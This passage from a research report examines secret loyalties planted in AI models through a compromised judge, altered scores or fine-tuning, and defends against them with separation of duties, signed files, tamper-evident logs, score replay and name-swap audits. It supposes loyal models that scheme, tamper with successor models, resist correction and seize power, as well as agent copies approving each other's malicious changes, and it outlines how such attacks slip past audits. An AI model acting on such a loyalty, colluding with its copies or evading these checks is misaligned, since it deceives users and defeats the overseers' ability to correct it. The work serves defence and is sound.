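- A loyalty with no password. The model pursues its principal's interests all the time, using everything it understands about its situation. It tampers with the development of later models so that they share the loyalty, and in the end those models seize power.
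- A loyalty behind a password. The model behaves normally until an insider introduces the password, which copies of the model then pass on to one another.
- Obedience behind a password. The model drops its safeguards and follows the instructions that come after the password. An insider could use it to plant a loyalty in a later model.

Davidson is much less worried about a model that obeys when given a password than about the loyal models, although the obedient model may be much harder to defend against. It is also the only one of these that resembles anything researchers have produced through feedback. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used to train a model so that a secret word switched off its refusals. Nobody has shown that attacking the judge or fine-tuning the model can produce loyalty that needs no password, so both columns of the table would be "unknown" for this worst case.

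In January 2026 Davidson also guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. The audits that Lamerton and Roger published in May failed whenever the auditor didn't know whom the model served. These failures don't contradict Davidson's guess, which was about a model that is always looking for opportunities, not one that acts only with one rare kind of user.

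### Would the loyalty come out as intended?

An attacker needs the model to have one particular loyalty, but training may produce a different one. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem (giving an AI system the aims its developers intend) and be confident of having solved it. If alignment is very hard, it is hard for attackers too, and both sides could lose, for instance if the attacker hands power to systems that seem loyal but have some other aim.

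Banerjee illustrates the objection with someone who trains a model to subtly favour North Korea's government on a few topics. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the plot. As a precedent for such unintended generalization, Banerjee cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned only on insecure computer code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans by AI.

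Even so, Banerjee doubts that the problem will stop attackers, because the planted preferences in *Phantom Transfer* and the loyalties built by Lamerton and Roger stayed within their intended bounds. In Lamerton and Roger's study, this was true only of models trained with contrasting examples. Both studies also trained models on text the attacker had shaped, so they provide little evidence about loyalties taught through scores.

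The objection also seems weaker than it sounds because a capable model already knows what a well-known government or party wants and how someone secretly working for it would behave. Training would only have to add the disposition to act on that knowledge, which might take far less data than teaching it all from scratch. But a disposition learned in a few kinds of conversation might not carry over to very different work, such as writing software for a rival government.

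The objection is probably stronger against one route than the other. A few earlier results hinted that training on feedback generalises more widely than training on imitation. Wide generalisation would help someone who wanted a broad loyalty but spoil a narrow one, as the leaking goblins suggest. Training on example answers that include contrasting cases seems better for limiting where the loyalty appears.

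The unreliability of an attack method also doesn't protect anyone if attackers are willing to gamble. The forum post supposes that many would accept a 90% risk of losing control to the AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. A less ambitious attempt that goes wrong could still leave the developer with a model whose aims nobody chose.

### The missing experiment

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open which ways of installing a loyalty are practical. Much of the answer would come from an experiment that installed the same conditional loyalty in one set of models through a judge and in another through example answers, at equal cost, and then had auditors examine both. Draganov and colleagues came closest to this by running both kinds of attack on one model. But they measured only a general, unconditional fondness, and their fine-tuning examples hid the target instead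 of stating what to do.

Audit results for fine-tuned models can't simply stand in for the missing results on models trained with a judge's scores. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each of their 14 hidden behaviours in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents that described the behaviour. Combined with two kinds of training against confession, this made four groups of 14 models. With the best tool, their AI investigator identified the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of its investigations of the two groups trained on documents. Its average over all four groups was 58%, so its average on the two groups trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. Since the behaviours were the same, most of the gap probably came from how the models had learned them. None of the models had learned its behaviour from a judge's scores, so the results don't show how often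 the investigator would identify the behaviour in one that had.

The hardest part of designing the comparison is deciding when two attacks use equal resources. Altering a thousand scores is not the same amount of tampering as altering a thousand conversations. The researchers could measure computing time, hours of work, or the number of separate permissions an insider would need, and the result might depend on the measure they chose. It would be better to test several resource limits and report how strong a loyalty the attacks produce under each.

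Matching the attacks on cost can also make the audit results misleading. If attacking the judge produced a weaker loyalty than fine-tuning, auditors would find it less often because there was less to find. A second comparison should therefore match models that act on the loyalty equally often, whatever they cost to train. Both comparisons also need clean models that have been through the same official training with an uncompromised judge and untampered data, so that auditors can't assume there is always something to find.

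One model per route would not be enough, because results varied so much between runs in the LASR experiment. Suppose auditors would catch 60% of the models from one route and 30% from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 42 independently trained models per route, each audited once. That is a lot of training, but it is feasible with small models, since Sheshadri and colleagues released 56.

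Davidson, writing for Forethought, proposes that a defending team first settle on its filters and audits, and that an attacking team then try to get past them, gaining more access each time it fails. Once an attack succeeds, it stays fixed while the defenders improve their methods. A comparison of attacking the judge with fine-tuning the model should also vary the defenders' access. Some auditors would only talk to the models, others would also get the weights and training data, and a third group would also see the judge's instructions and scores. Testing the models again after further uncompromised training would show which route produces the more durable loyalty.

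The danger of this work is that a successful method would also show others how to build a secretly loyal model. The loyalty could be to a fictional company and concern something harmless. One of the researchers behind *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests building such models and publishing what auditors learn from them, but not how they were made.

If the judge could not install the loyalty with realistic resources, developers could concentrate on their training data and on preventing swaps. If the judge could install it, and only the auditors with the judge's records found it, a company that deletes those records after each run would be destroying the evidence it most needed to detect the loyalty.

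## Separating duties in a feedback pipeline

An employee who can rewrite the judge's instructions, approve the new wording, start the training run and delete the records afterwards can bias a model without help. Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it. In a feedback pipeline, it can ensure that several people have examined the constitution and the judge, and that the versions they examined are the ones used to train the model. It does not guarantee that the constitution is good or that the judge is fair.

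### Two keys and an audit trail

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is better than a lock needing one. If different people hold the keys, one dishonest or deceived person can't open the lock. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. Another principle, least privilege, gives each person and program only the access that the job requires. This limits the damage each can do and leaves fewer people and programs to investigate after a misuse.

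They had less faith in mechanisms that only record a break-in. A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet is useful because a thief has to damage the cabinet, which the next user will notice. An intruder in a computer system may cause no visible damage and can sometimes erase the record of the intrusion, so the logs also need protection.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which mattered most to the military, and neglected integrity, which mattered more to businesses. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their policy combined separation of duties with an audit trail and "well-formed transactions". The last term means that people change data only through approved procedures and never directly. (NIST is the US National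 Institute of Standards and Technology.)

Separation can apply to each transaction instead of to each job. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue checks, but may not issue a check for a voucher they prepared. In the same way, a researcher could write one change to a judge and approve a colleague's change. This lets a small team with no full-time approvers apply the principle.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's current catalogue of controls, includes guidance on separation of duties, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces. The guidance says that people who administer access rights should not also administer audits, and that violations can span several systems. That is a risk in a feedback pipeline, where the constitution may be in a document store, the scoring code in a code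 repository and the judge's weights on a computing cluster. Someone with modest rights in each system could control the outcome without appearing to have much power in any of them.

G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces another control, which requires two authorised people to approve certain commands and suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* gives an older wording of a third control, which also requires two people to move or delete audit records.

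### Who may change what

The table applies these rules to a feedback pipeline. It shows one workable division, and a company with different teams would divide the duties differently. Running a part means putting an approved version of it into use.

| Part | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who runs it | Who audits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | Alignment team | Two people from different teams outside it | Operators | Audit team; most employees can read it |
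| Judge weights | Judge team | Evaluation team, after comparing them with the previous judge | Operators | Audit team |
| Judge instructions | Judge team | Alignment and evaluation teams | Operators | Audit team; most employees can read them |
| Training prompts and example answers | Data team | Evaluation team, after reading a sample | Operators | Audit team |
| Scoring code | Training engineers | Another engineer and the evaluation team | Operators | Audit team |
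| Policy checkpoints | The training program only | Evaluation team, before the next stage uses them | Operators | Audit team, by comparing file fingerprints |
| Release | Product team proposes it | Evaluation and security teams, separately | Deployment staff | Audit team and an outside auditor |

Operators can start a run only from approved versions, which they can't edit. Auditors have read-only access to everything. The people who grant access rights have no control over the logs.

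The data team and the judge team do not approve each other's changes, because the attack in *Insider Training* needed both a biased judge and planted prompts. If they did, one person on each team could complete the attack without anyone else seeing it. The evaluation team approves many changes, which could make it a bottleneck. But it writes and runs nothing, so a dishonest member would still need someone else to make a malicious change.

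A simpler way to protect a constitution would be to let only the alignment team edit it, with no outside approval. This would shut out a rogue engineer elsewhere in the company, but it would also make the alignment team the best place to plant a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne raise a similar objection to one of their own proposals. They suggest splitting the work on data filters among several teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They concede that this would concentrate power among the few researchers who do understand it, and might lead to worse filters.

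The objection applies well to sole control, but much less to a restriction on who may write the text. If the alignment team drafts the text but cannot approve or deploy it, and most employees can read it, the team's members gain little power over the model.

Letting many employees read the constitution and the judge's instructions conflicts with another of Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations. They advise keeping filters confidential because an attacker who knows how a filter works can prepare data that passes it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend openness by default. They think a design should remain secure when attackers know it, and that only something small and easily guarded, such as a key, should be secret. A developer can partly follow both recommendations by letting employees read these documents while auditors keep secret which answers they will re-score and which beneficiaries they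 will test for.

### Approving a change and keeping the record

Under multi-party authorization, a change takes effect only after several named people approve it. Suppose the judge team rewrites a sentence in the judge's instructions. Software computes a hash of the new file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each approver reads the change and signs the hash with a private digital key. When a training run starts, the software loads the instructions only if their hash matches the approved one and all the required signatures are valid.

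Refusing to load unsigned files is the most important step, because a rule that employees can skip doesn't stop someone who is willing to break it. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, and someone got around it.

A signature proves who approved which file, but not that the approver understood it. To understand a judge's weights before approving them, the evaluation team has to rely on tests. It could have the old and new judges score the same answers and investigate any subject on which their scores differ.

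A tamper-evident log preserves the history. Write $e_n$ for the newest entry, $h_{n-1}$ for the hash stored with the entry before it and $H$ for the hash function. The log then stores

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

with the new entry. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate all of them, so somebody outside the attacker's reach, such as an outside auditor, has to keep a copy of the latest hash. The rewritten log would not match that copy. The method can't stop anyone from destroying the log, and it can't correct an entry that was false from the start. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that allows data to be written once and never changed, with copies in several places and regular checks of the hashes.

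For each release, they want the log to record who approved it, which tests the model went through and how the model is supposed to behave. They also want a record of which model wrote each sample of synthetic training data. Scores need similar records. A complete record of a score would include the prompt, the answer, the judge's verdict, the reward that the training algorithm received, any random seed, and the hashes of the judge, its instructions and the scoring code.

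Storage is a serious obstacle to some of these proposals, but not to keeping score records. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the policy's weights, along with much else, at every training step, and expect this to create major bottlenecks. At 5 kilobytes each, ten million score records would take up 50 gigabytes, less than the 64 gigabytes needed for a single copy of a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Records of long agentic tasks would be larger, but storing them would still cost much less than saving every version of the policy.

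### Checking which judge ran

An approved file in a repository doesn't show that the training run used it. Someone could load a different judge, or replace the approved one halfway through the run. The team operating the run shouldn't be the only one to confirm which files were loaded. A separate program that the operators can't change could hash the judge, constitution, instructions and scoring code in use, compare the hashes with those of the signed versions, and log the result.

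Saltzer and Schroeder recommend checking every access and being sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing an earlier result. For a feedback pipeline, that means repeating the comparison throughout the run, not just at the start, and certainly whenever the judge restarts.

Banerjee and Aarne propose similar checks for models in public use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They consider integrity much harder to verify during training, because the weights change so often that there is no stable hash to compare them with. That difficulty applies to the policy, but the judge and its instructions usually stay the same for a whole run, so a developer can check them almost as easily as a deployed model. Some developers update the judge as the policy improves, so each new version would need its own approval and hash.

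This method fails for a rented judge because the customer never receives the weights, so cannot hash them. The supplier could sign a statement of which version produced each score, but the customer would have to trust the supplier's equipment. The customer can at least have the judge score the same set of answers before, during and after the run, and look for changes in the scores. Each test should also include some new answers, in case the supplier learns to recognise the repeated ones.

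Verification is harder for people outside the company. Banerjee and Aarne want security standards to cover "model spec attestation", which means proving to a user that a model was trained with a particular model spec or constitution. Such a proof would have to connect the published text to the judge's instructions, then to the scores, and finally to the released weights. The last connection runs through training, and Banerjee and Aarne think verifying training needs more research. Even a perfect proof would cover only the text, not the judge's weights.

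### Replaying the scores

Checking hashes shows which files were loaded, but someone could still alter the scores on their way from the judge to the training algorithm. Auditors can look for this by rerunning the approved judge on a sample of recorded answers, with the same settings, and comparing the results with the rewards the training algorithm received. They should take the judge from the signed store, not the training cluster, and choose the sample at random after the run, so that nobody can know in advance which scores will be checked.

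If a share $f$ of the scores has been altered and the auditors replay $n$ of them, they find at least one altered score with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the scores are altered, 300 replays give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered score. The total number of scores hardly matters, so 300 replays work about as well for a run with ten million scores as for one with a hundred thousand. The same chance requires about 3,000 replays if one score in a thousand is altered, and about 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. Both numbers are still small compared with the number of scores in a training run that uses millions.

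The experiments described earlier suggest that alterations on this scale can matter. Yue and Vance changed a model's behaviour across a whole category of questions by altering 12 of 750 verdicts, or 1.6%. Replaying fewer than 190 verdicts would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones.

Auditors can find false scores with fewer replays if they suspect a particular beneficiary. Suppose that 2% of answers mention a certain bank and that an attacker altered the scores of half of those answers, so that 1% of all scores are false. If auditors replayed five of the answers that mention the bank, chosen at random, they would find at least one false score with a probability of about 97%. But replaying only those answers would miss a bias towards anyone the auditors hadn't thought of, so they should also replay a random sample of all answers.

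All of this assumes that an honest replay gives exactly the same score, but the same model can return slightly different scores on different machines or when answers are batched differently. Banerjee and Aarne note that training runs have this problem too, and that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. A single score is much easier to replay than a run because errors don't build up from step to step, but auditors may still have to tolerate small differences.

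That tolerance is risky under GRPO, where a tiny bonus can have as much effect as a large one if the answers otherwise score the same. An attacker could therefore try to hide a bias among the rounding errors. Genuine rounding errors should average out to about zero for every subject, whereas a planted bonus would always shift scores in the same direction. The auditors should examine the average difference for each subject as well as the size of each difference.

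Exact replay can't reveal a bias in the approved judge. If the judge gives higher scores to responses that favor a certain politician, every score will still match on replay.

### A judge of different origin

To look for bias in the approved judge, a developer can compare it with a judge from another company, trained on different data. The comparison is much less sensitive than a replay because two honest judges often disagree. Suppose they normally disagree about 10% of answers, and tampering raises this to 11%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditors need approximately

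$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}600$$

answers. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and represent the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The calculation also assumes that the auditors know the normal rate to be exactly 10%. If they have to estimate it from an earlier, clean run, they need about 11,600 answers from each run.

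Even then, they would know only that disagreement had increased. The policy's answers change during training, and the judges may disagree more about the new answers even if none of them has been compromised. If one judge is biased, the disagreement rate alone doesn't show which.

Swapping names is a more direct test when the auditors have a suspect. They take an answer that recommends one bank, change only the bank's name, and have the judge score both versions. If the answer is equally accurate for both banks, an unbiased judge's score differences should average about zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 100 pairs are enough to detect an average bias of 0.05 points with the same error rates as before. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries would take about 20,000 pairs, which is feasible, but about ten innocent names would fail by chance at the 5% level, so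 the auditors would have to retest every name that failed, using new answers.

A judge from a different model family than the policy could also score the training run itself. Hidden preferences passed less readily between unrelated models in the earlier experiments, so this would probably reduce transfer through unrelated text, though it might not prevent it. It would not help against a judge that openly rewards praise, since a policy from any family can learn from that.

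A majority vote among several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of answers, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the evidence gives little reason to expect independence. Yue and Vance's five judges shared many of their mistakes, and the models from three companies that Betley and colleagues tested as graders shared a bias. Judges from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, or from each other's output. A developer should therefore measure how often its judges make the same mistakes before counting them as separate safeguards.

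Each additional judge is another model that somebody has to check. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. Rules about who may change the judge should therefore also cover any model that audits it.

### The controls against each attack

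The next table shows how each control would affect the attacks from earlier sections. "Stops" means the attack would not take effect, "exposes" means someone could find it afterwards, and "misses" means the control gives no protection. The entries are based on reasoning, since none of the experiments described earlier tested an attack against these controls.

| Control | Judge that rewards praise | Judge with a hidden preference | Poisoned supplier data or judge | Changed constitution | Direct fine-tuning |
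| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by several people | Stops it if the instructions state the bias | Stops biased instructions; misses altered weights | Misses it | Stops a plain clause; may miss a subtle one | Stops blatant examples; misses disguised ones |
| Signed versions, checked during the run | Stops an unapproved judge | Stops an unapproved judge | Stops a later swap; misses earlier poisoning | Stops unapproved text | Stops unapproved data and swapped models |
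| Tamper-evident log | Exposes who made the change | Exposes who made the change | Exposes which supplier was involved | Exposes who made the change | Exposes who added the examples |
| Exact replay | Exposes altered scores; misses an approved bias | Exposes altered scores; misses an approved bias | Misses it | Exposes scores given under a different text | Misses it, because no scores are involved |
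| Different judge or swapped names | May expose it | May expose it | May expose a biased judge | May expose favouritism | Misses it |

The praise reward in *Insider Training* would be the easiest to stop, because any approver who read the judge's instructions would have asked about it. An insider might answer that the extra score was for a study of tone. To check that answer, the approver would need to know the run's purpose, which is a good reason to apply Banerjee and Aarne's rule about recording the intended behaviour to training runs as well as releases.

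Separated duties would also have obstructed the main experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, because the table of permissions assigns the judge's instructions and the calculation of its choices to different teams. A preference in the judge's weights would be harder to catch. Auditors can't swap names in lists of numbers, but they can test the same judge on ordinary answers that contain names. Banerjee and Aarne also advise special scrutiny of training data written by the model being trained, because of subliminal learning.

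Signatures offer a buyer less protection. They prove that a dataset or judge hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but a dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned file. Banerjee and Aarne would treat outside data with extra suspicion and want suppliers to provide records that trace it to its origin, but they say reliable methods for this still need research. Meanwhile, a buyer that logs which supplier provided each file can at least identify other models that may contain the same poison.

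Requiring a second person to approve changes to the constitution is more likely to stop an obvious change than one whose effect is hidden. If xAI's account is right, a second approver would probably have stopped the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt. But an innocent-looking sentence could get past every reader, so approvers should also see the results of a name-swapping test before they sign.

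None of the checks on scores would detect direct fine-tuning. To guard against it, the developer has to control who can add training examples and verify that the model it serves is the one it approved. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against someone replacing the model's weights with a poisoned copy.

A calculation in their report shows why controlling access to data matters. In an earlier experiment by others, 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker would need about 287 million tokens, still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. Pre-training uses too much public text for a developer to control who writes it, but post-training data is small and private enough, for the most part, that the developer can. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional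 Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests restricting access to a safety classifier's training data inside the company, since a few poisoned examples can compromise the classifier.

### Testing the separation

Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking whether data filters still work by planting samples that the filters should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters. The same kind of test would work for the whole pipeline. Without telling the approvers or auditors, a company could submit for approval a judge with a known, harmless bias, or alter a few scores in a test run. The result would show whether they examine what they sign, which the company couldn't learn from logs.

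A more demanding test would be to give an attacking team the permissions of one role in the table and see whether it could get a biased judge into a training run. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running such exercises on a copy of the pipeline, because an attack could ruin a real run. They suggest starting with broad access and reducing it in later rounds. If a team with only the judge team's permissions succeeded, the company would know that its separation of duties did not work in practice.

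These measures would slow researchers down. Banerjee and Aarne expect many of their proposals to reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and want research into versions that are easier to use. If every experiment needed two approvals, people would probably approve changes without reading them. A company could let researchers change judges freely in small experiments, and require signatures only when a judge, text or dataset enters a run whose model might be released or used to train another. It would then need to keep checkpoints from the unrestricted experiments out of those runs.

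The protection a pipeline needs depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary standards at three levels. The lowest would defend against insiders and criminal groups with up to $1 million and about ten experienced people. The middle level assumes about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest assumes 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. Dividing permissions among teams mainly addresses the lowest level, where one employee acts alone. A state that could recruit people in several teams would gain the permissions of each.

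## Where separated duties fail

Separation of duties works only if the people who hold the different permissions decide independently. They may not if an executive chose them for their obedience, or if they have secretly agreed to cooperate. Copies of a single AI model doing several people's jobs may not disagree with one another either. In all these cases, the signatures would be valid and the log would look normal.

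### An order from the top

Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve more scrutiny than other insiders. They can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to catch them. If software refuses unsigned files, an override is easy to notice because the executive would have to get an engineer to change the software. An executive would attract less attention by appointing cooperative approvers, which breaks no rule.

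An executive could also give the order openly inside the company and call it a product decision. News networks have editorial policies and social media platforms moderate content, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is already hard to tell editorial standards from enforced loyalty in such organisations. If a manager asked for a judge that marked down "unfair" criticism of the company, employees might build it in good faith. xAI said the new employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 also meant to help. Even if fifty people knew about such a judge, the resulting loyalty would still be secret if nobody told the model's users, operators or auditors.

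Executives also have more time than most attackers. In the May 2026 essay discussed earlier, Banerjee points out that a loyalty planted nine months into a year-long training run has to survive the last three months, so the attacker would also have to teach the model to resist correction. Waiting until the end of the run may not avoid this problem, because developers keep training their leading models after release. An executive could instead keep the biased judge in use.

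Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for unaccountable power at the top of a company. These cases show that a deception can last for years in a company with many employees. They don't establish how often an executive would want a loyal model, and there is no publicly documented case of an executive ordering one.

An open order is risky for the attacker because many people hear it. Any of them could go to the board, a regulator or a journalist, and legal protection for whistleblowers makes this more likely. But employees report only what they recognise as wrong, and they may see nothing wrong with a slanted rubric presented as editorial policy. Whistleblower protection also doesn't help if the attacker works alone. Banerjee expects senior leaders to be among the last people AI replaces, so as AI replaced other staff, fewer colleagues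 could refuse or report an executive's order.

### Approvers who cooperate

A two-person rule is much weaker when the attacker can choose the second person. Suppose that 1% of employees would knowingly approve a malicious change, and that a change needs one approver from each of two teams of 20. If software picks the approvers at random, the chance that both are willing is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If the attacker picks them and knows who is willing, the attack needs only one such person in each team, which has probability

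$$\left(1-0.99^{20}\right)^2\approx 0.033$$

or 3.3%, more than 300 times as high. Random assignment costs a company almost nothing, and it works better than rotating the duty on a schedule that everyone can read.

An ordinary employee usually doesn't know who would join a plot, and asking the wrong colleague could expose it. An intelligence service can recruit more easily because it can approach people outside work, over several years, without telling any of them about the others. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research on its own. Nobody outside the intelligence services could check this forecast. Random assignment still helps against a state with recruits in both teams, because the recruits would have to wait until the software happened to pick them together.

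### One model in several roles

AI agents now do much of the work that the table of permissions divides among teams. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes how developers are having agents first carry out AI research, then review it, and eventually make the decisions about it. As of November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Agents also supply the reward signal in post-training and do most of the monitoring of other agents.

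One model could write a change to the scoring code, review that change, and act as the judge whose verdicts the code processes. The access records would show three accounts with separate permissions. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of malicious changes, both miss the same change 1% of the time. Two copies of one model tend to miss the same changes, so adding the second copy may barely lower the 10% miss rate. If the model is loyal to someone, both copies might approve every change that serves that person. A company could guard against this by counting all copies of a model, and all models trained from the same checkpoint, as one person under a two-person rule.

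People see very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published figures that the company's monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces an implied total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which monitors flag about 100,000 and people read about 50. These figures cover the safety monitoring of agents and don't measure how many people approve a new judge. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the general direction of research and make the most consequential decisions. But a one-line edit to a judge's instructions could look like routine coding and never reach the people who make those decisions.

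Human approval may not help much if the approver relies on an AI agent's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an agent was secretly instructed to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't say how many would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear. They suggest testing whether approvers think for themselves by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers reject. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human approvers.

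A slow response does less harm when the threat is a corrupt judge than when it is an agent attacking a computer system. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A developer that found a biased judge after the same delay could return to a checkpoint saved before it introduced the judge. It would lose only a few hours of training if it had kept the checkpoint and no other model had trained on the policy's answers in the meantime.

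### The price of waiting for people

As agents get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed to change a judge. If a change takes ten hours to write and test and two hours to approve, approval accounts for 17% of the total. If agents cut the writing and testing to one hour, approval accounts for 67%, and dropping it would make the process three times as fast, compared with 1.2 times before. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards removing such steps, and they quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Much of that waiting probably has nothing to do with security approvals, since agents also wait whenever their users are away.

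How much signatures slow training depends on how many changes need one. If a judge needs a signature only before it enters a major training run, even a day's delay would matter little to a run lasting months. Requiring a signature for every change is harder when agents revise the judge many times during a run. The company could then have people approve limits on how the judge may change and check afterwards that it stayed within them, but a small bias might fit within those limits.

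### Five advantages for defenders

Banerjee's essay is more optimistic than these cases suggest. It gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. These reasons concern secret loyalties in general, and some hold up better than others when the attacker has compromised a judge.

Auditors benefit most from the small number of plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones, counting every technical insider. At 100 name-swapped pairs per candidate, as in the earlier calculation, auditors could test a judge for favouritism with 2,500 pairs for the high-priority group, or 200,000 pairs for 2,000 people. This takes far less computation than holding long conversations with a finished model, because a judge only has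 to return scores. But the test could still miss favouritism that doesn't involve the candidate's name. Banerjee's list also leaves out the ordinary companies and products that an employee with modest aims might want to promote.

Banerjee also suggests that defenders could carry out the attack themselves to learn what a tampered model looks like. They cannot do the same for accidental misalignment, because nobody knows how to produce it on demand. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning that the attack might yield a detection method, not that it probably will. A developer that has kept a suspect judge is well placed to try, because it can train one small policy with that judge and another with the previous judge, then compare the two. But defenders know of no way to install a loyalty through a judge, so they have no example of the traces it would leave. The traces of other attacks may be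 a poor guide, since the auditors' success in *AuditBench* varied greatly with how a model had learned a given behaviour.

According to Banerjee, defenders also need to trace an attack to its author only once. The company can then dismiss the culprit, other AI companies can refuse to hire them, and prosecutors can bring charges. Attacks through an AI judge are harder to trace because a slight bias looks like an honest mistake, although a signed log would at least show who changed what. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but they know of no case that tests whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers employees who corrupt a model through legitimate access. Someone who tampered with an AI judge for a domestic politician might therefore face less risk of prosecution than a foreign agent. Banerjee concedes that states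 are hard to prosecute or expel from a network, and an executive behind an attack may be the person who decides on dismissals.

Catching the culprit doesn't repair the models either. The developer would have to find every policy trained with the judge and every dataset those policies generated. OpenAI's goblin problem had spread to a later model's training data before anyone found the cause, which suggests that this search could be long.

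The least helpful advantage is that defenders can concentrate on what people write to AI systems. This relies on Banerjee's forecast that attackers will direct an AI researcher to do the technical work, which may be right for a sophisticated loyalty. But a person can rewrite a sentence in a judge's instructions by hand, leaving no conversation to monitor. Even when an agent makes the edit, a request to reward a more positive tone about a certain country could pass for ordinary product work.

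### Several suppliers, one judge

The remaining advantage is that models from different companies can check each other's work. Banerjee and Aarne make a related proposal that governments buy AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have employees compare their output.

A shared judge could greatly weaken this protection. Suppose that each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of selling a compromised model. If the risks are independent, the chance that both models are compromised is 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk instead comes from a judge that both rent, that chance rises to about 1%, or 25 times as high, even though each model's own risk is still 2%. A buyer can't tell from the models' names whether the suppliers used the same judge, and would have to ask each one which outside judges, reward models and preference data it had used.

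Comparing models also works better for some tasks than for others. If two models recommend different banks, the buyer has a reason to look further, but the models might disagree even if neither is secretly loyal. A model that acts on its loyalty once in a thousand tasks would be caught only if the buyer happened to send one of those tasks to a second model. Banerjee adds that cross-checking would fail if one company pulled far ahead of the others, and thinks this is more likely than not.

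### Who audits the auditors' employer

An outside auditor doesn't work for the executive whose orders might be the problem, but still depends on the company for access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that most third-party auditors can only query a model. The one team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game had the same limitation. To find a compromised judge, an auditor would also need access to the judge and its records.

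Recent experience with access is mixed. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far. However, redactions cover most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

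Government auditors also have a conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every US institution now able to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch, which also buys AI, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Officials might not need to ask for anything, because companies learn to anticipate what a powerful customer wants. If a company quietly tuned its judge to please an administration, the result would be a secret loyalty even though no official had requested it.

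The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. It argues that AI companies might welcome this because they could truthfully tell an official that nobody can plant a loyalty without detection. Current audits don't justify that claim. The proposal makes more sense as a way to keep one branch of government from being both the possible principal and the only examiner, though an office that answers to Congress would face political pressure too.

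### Practice in December 2026

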